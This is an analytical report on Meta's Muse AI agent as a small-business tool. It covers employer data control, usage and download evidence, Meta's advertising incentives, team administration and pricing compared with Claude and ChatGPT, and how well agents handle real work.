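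An employer has the least control over its data when an employee leaves. The company can close the employee's Dropbox account and cancel any API keys, which stops Muse from fetching anything new. But the contracts, notes and deal tracker already on the virtual machine stay in the former employee's personal account, which the company can't open. The company can ask the person to delete them, and an employment contract may require it, but the company can't verify that they did.

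## How far do the connectors make Muse a workplace agent?

The connectors make Muse a plausible work agent for someone who runs a small business, who can give it a business goal and let it draw on the firm's books, designs and advertising results. A larger company can't yet roll it out to its staff, because each employee needs a personal account that the employer can't manage.

### Giving Muse a business goal

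Foroudian gives two examples of goals an owner might set, "run my business" and "find new customers". Goals like these leave Muse to decide part of what needs doing, whereas with an ordinary task, such as making a poster, the owner has already decided.

Meta says Muse helps turn a goal into a plan, coordinates the user's time and resources, and then moves the work forward on its own. Suppose a plumber wants five more boiler repairs a month. Muse might check QuickBooks for the jobs that paid best, find which Instagram posts drew the most interest, and draft a post offering an autumn boiler check. The plumber would approve the post, and a month later Muse could count the boiler invoices to check whether repairs had increased.

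"Run my business" is a much harder goal because no single number shows whether Muse has met it. Muse would have to guess what the plumber cares about, and it might try to increase sales when the plumber would rather have fewer evening jobs.

Muse can also raise issues and ideas without being asked. Foroudian describes it watching the owner's email, calendar and business results for problems or opportunities, and mentions an Ideas tab that suggests content, campaigns and better ways of working. Revell (2026), in *Meta puts popular new tool in hands of small businesses*, goes further, describing Muse as autonomously drafting advertising campaigns, analysing social media results and managing calendars. This slightly overstates its autonomy in advertising, since Muse needs approval before it publishes or spends anything.

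In its launch post for Muse, Meta already offered help with "big audacious goals", including a training plan that adjusts as the rest of the user's life changes. The September announcement added business skills and access to business records. This is a substantial change, because a growth plan based on actual sales, campaign results and customer questions should be better than one based on what the owner remembers to type.

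### Who uses Muse for work?

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that many small business owners, including plumbers, grocery store owners and farmers, already use Muse to find efficiencies. Hutchinson reported the statement on 29 September, qualifying it with the word "apparently".

Muse had been on sale for only three weeks by then, and Meta announced the work connectors that same day. Unless the owners had early access, most of them must have been relying on Muse's launch features. Wang's statement is therefore better evidence that people use Muse for work than that the connectors help them do it. Wang also has an obvious interest in saying so, and "many" could mean hundreds or hundreds of thousands of owners.

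The download figures are more impressive but are weaker evidence of use at work. Dominguez wrote in September that Muse had beaten ChatGPT's launch by three to one, and Hall reported in October that it had spent weeks as the top iPhone app. App Store charts mostly reflect recent downloads, so someone who installs Muse to plan a holiday, or who opens it once and forgets about it, counts the same as a grocer who uses it to reorder stock.

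OODA Loop's *Zuckerberg launches Meta Small Business* reports that more than 250 million small businesses worldwide use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. Meta can advertise Muse to these businesses, but the figure doesn't show how many have tried it. A useful figure would be the number of people who link a business tool and still use it a month later.

### Is Muse still a consumer product?

Meta still markets Muse mainly for errands. It brought the agent to the European Union on 7 December. *Meet Muse* (2026) opens with a ski weekend in the French Alps, clothes in Milan from the user's saved Reels (short Instagram videos), and handmade Christmas gifts in Berlin. A business owner in Berlin who wants to connect the firm's accounting records should check which connectors the app offers there before paying for a plan.

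Meta also added outside partners for shopping before it added them for office work. Muse could pay through Stripe's Link from the start, and Meta said Muse was the first AI agent to have Link's purchase protections, which cover price drops. A small firm could buy printer ink this way, but Link is a wallet for one person. A company with several buyers usually wants spending limits for each of them and a record of who ordered what.

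Foroudian writes that Muse can't close a firm's books, handle payroll or file taxes, and doesn't replace an accountant. Foroudian recommends it for very small teams and people working alone, and considers it less suitable for businesses with complex regulatory obligations. By those criteria, Muse suits a florist with two assistants better than a medical practice of the same size, which has to account for where its patients' records go.

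Foroudian's article is the only source for the claim that there is no shared team licence, and Meta could have added one since October. The claim is consistent with the missing administrator controls.

This doesn't prove that Meta wants to keep Muse out of large companies. Meta (2026) announced the Meta Enterprise Platform on 28 September, one day before Muse for Small Business, and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai as its chief enterprise platform officer. Hutchinson (2026) reports that Meta intends the platform to help companies use Muse agents in their internal operations.

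Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent* lists four parts:

- Muse itself, as a chat interface
- Business Agent, an existing Meta service for messaging
- an API, through which a company's own software can use Meta's AI
- Muse Code, the coding agent

Meta has a plan for staff as well as owners, but it is a separate offer, the enterprise platform. That platform would be the natural place for the controls employers lack, such as a way to switch off training for everyone at once, but it isn't clear whether Meta has built them. An employee who downloads Muse from the App Store and links the office Dropbox shouldn't assume any enterprise protections apply.

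Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, published on 12 October 2026, presents these newer models as the company's most capable, built for "personal and professional agentic tasks". A better model could help Muse plan a campaign or read a ledger, but it wouldn't give an employer any control over the account.

### What Meta gains from business users

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, and Muse's connection to Meta ad accounts could increase that revenue. EMARKETER's *Meta’s ad performance updates lower barriers for SMBs* cites figures from the SBE Council, a US small-business group, showing that 64% of US small businesses promote themselves on social media and 35% pay for online ads on any platform. So at least 29% promote themselves on social media without buying online ads.

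Some of those owners have no money for ads. Others may lack the time or skill to write an ad, choose an audience and work out whether it paid off. Muse can help the second group by looking at which ads and posts have done well and drafting a new campaign. Meta gets paid once the owner approves the spending.

The owner may gain too, if the ads work. But Meta makes money when Muse recommends Instagram ads, not when it recommends a phone call. Suppose a florist spends $500 on Instagram ads and gains ten customers, at a cost of $50 per customer. An email to past customers takes $100 worth of the florist's time and brings in five orders, at a cost of $20 per order. An adviser with no stake in the choice would probably suggest starting with the email.

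Nobody has published evidence that Muse steers owners towards Meta's ads. It is still sensible to ask Muse for at least one option without advertising, and to judge a campaign by the sales in QuickBooks as well as Meta's figures.

Meta was pursuing small businesses before it launched Muse. OODA Loop reports that Mark Zuckerberg made small business a company-wide priority and invited employees to join the effort, while other AI companies pursued large enterprises. On 19 August Meta released a Mac app for Meta AI, its older assistant. The same day, it let small businesses connect their Facebook and Instagram analytics, Meta Ads and Google Workspace to Meta AI, according to Relevant Audience's *Meta lets small businesses plug their own data into Meta AI*.

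The August tools were for creators as well as shops. Axios quoted a prompt suggested by Meta in which the user asks what has worked best on their Instagram account over the past month and requests a report every Monday. EMARKETER's *Meta AI integrations give SMB advertisers a shortcut from insights to execution* adds that Meta AI can compare a business with similar brands using their public posts. Meta described the release as a first step towards products that would automate parts of a firm's promotion.

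Muse for Small Business followed less than six weeks later, so the move into work looks planned. The launch also left owners with two Meta assistants whose jobs overlap. Relevant Audience reports that heavier business use of Meta AI will require a subscription called Meta One, whereas Muse has its own Power and Maximum plans. An owner who only wants a weekly report on Instagram posts may not need Muse.

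An owner also doesn't need Muse to run Meta ads with AI. In April Meta opened its ad system to outside assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Meta opens ad platform to third-party AI tools* describes connectors, then in open beta, that let advertisers use ordinary language to create and edit campaigns, check results and manage a product catalogue, without a developer's credentials. Meta seems content to sell ads through whichever assistant the owner prefers. This makes it less likely that Muse for Small Business exists only to sell ads, though it may well help sell them.

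The investor newsletter Uncover Alpha reports that Zuckerberg also wants Muse to pay for itself by helping people earn and save money, with Meta taking a very small cut of each transaction. The seller might pay this fee. A florist could then use Muse to plan a Valentine's Day campaign and also pay Meta when a customer's Muse orders the roses. If so, the shopping and business features support each other, and the checkout partners are weaker evidence that Meta isn't serious about work.

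### How Muse compares with Claude and ChatGPT

Claude and ChatGPT connected to work software before Muse existed. In January 2026, Anthropic introduced interactive connectors for Asana, Canva and Figma, which let people see and adjust their work from those tools in a Claude conversation. Intuit expanded its QuickBooks links for Claude and ChatGPT in July, two months before Muse launched. Google's Gemini also connects to QuickBooks and Canva.

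| | Muse | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the ten work tools it covers | All ten | At least Asana, Canva, Figma, Notion and QuickBooks | At least Canva, Figma and QuickBooks |
| Changing records in QuickBooks | Unconfirmed | Yes, including sales from quote to payment | Yes, including sales from quote to payment |
| Creating Meta ad campaigns | Yes, but they stay paused until someone activates them | Yes, through Meta's connector | Yes, through Meta's connector |
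| Team administration | None announced for personal accounts | Organisations can set up shared connections | Organisations can manage a workspace and limit its members' permissions |
| Price for one person | Free for most uses, then $20 or $100 a month | $20 a month for the basic paid plan in 2025 | $20 a month for the basic paid plan in 2025 |

The number of tools matters less than it might seem from the table, because most owners use only a few of the ten and all three assistants can reach other services. A bookkeeper would care more about the second row. Anthropic lists payroll planning and the monthly close among the jobs Claude can help with, while Foroudian rules out payroll and closing the books for Muse.

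Muse falls furthest short as a workplace agent in team administration. A university or company can decide which connectors its members may use with ChatGPT or Claude, but with Muse an employer can only set limits in the connected tools themselves.

Muse's lower price doesn't make up for this. Five people on its Power plan would pay $100 a month in total. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both charged $25 to $30 a month per person for their team plans, or $125 to $150 for five people, though prices may have changed since. A saving of $25 to $50 a month is small compared with the trouble of recovering a client's files from a former employee's personal account.

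For one person, the choice is closer. Muse is free for light use, and an owner who spends the day answering customers in WhatsApp can message it there. It also reads analytics directly from an Instagram professional account and a Facebook Page, so a café that finds most of its customers on Instagram has good reason to try Muse first. For a design studio that needs an agent to revise Figma files or raise invoices, the evidence for Claude is better, because Anthropic and Intuit have described much more of what their connectors can do.

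### How well can an agent do paid work?

There is little hands-on evidence about Muse at work. Columbus got a sales tracker and a spreadsheet edit from it. Both were real office tasks, but neither tested how well Muse works with messy accounting records or a project that six people are editing.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often other AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

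Agents have become much more capable since then, so that score is weak evidence of what they can do now. It also doesn't measure Muse, which runs on Meta's own models and came out almost a year later.

An owner's requests also differ from freelance projects, where a freelancer gets a brief and some files and hands over a finished piece of work. An owner might ask for twenty small things in a week, such as finding an invoice or drafting a reply, and most would be far easier than a whole project. Muse could do well at these even if it would fail most of the projects in the index. But a wrong change to live business records can affect customers before anyone notices, while a poor freelance design only wastes time.

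An owner can learn more by testing Muse on the firm's own records. The owner could ask it to list the unusual expenses in a month the bookkeeper has already checked, without telling it what the bookkeeper found. If the bookkeeper found eight problems and Muse lists twenty expenses that include six of them, Muse has missed two problems and given the owner fourteen other entries to check. At two minutes each, those take 28 minutes. That may be worthwhile for a firm that has nobody to check its books, but a firm with a good bookkeeper would gain little.
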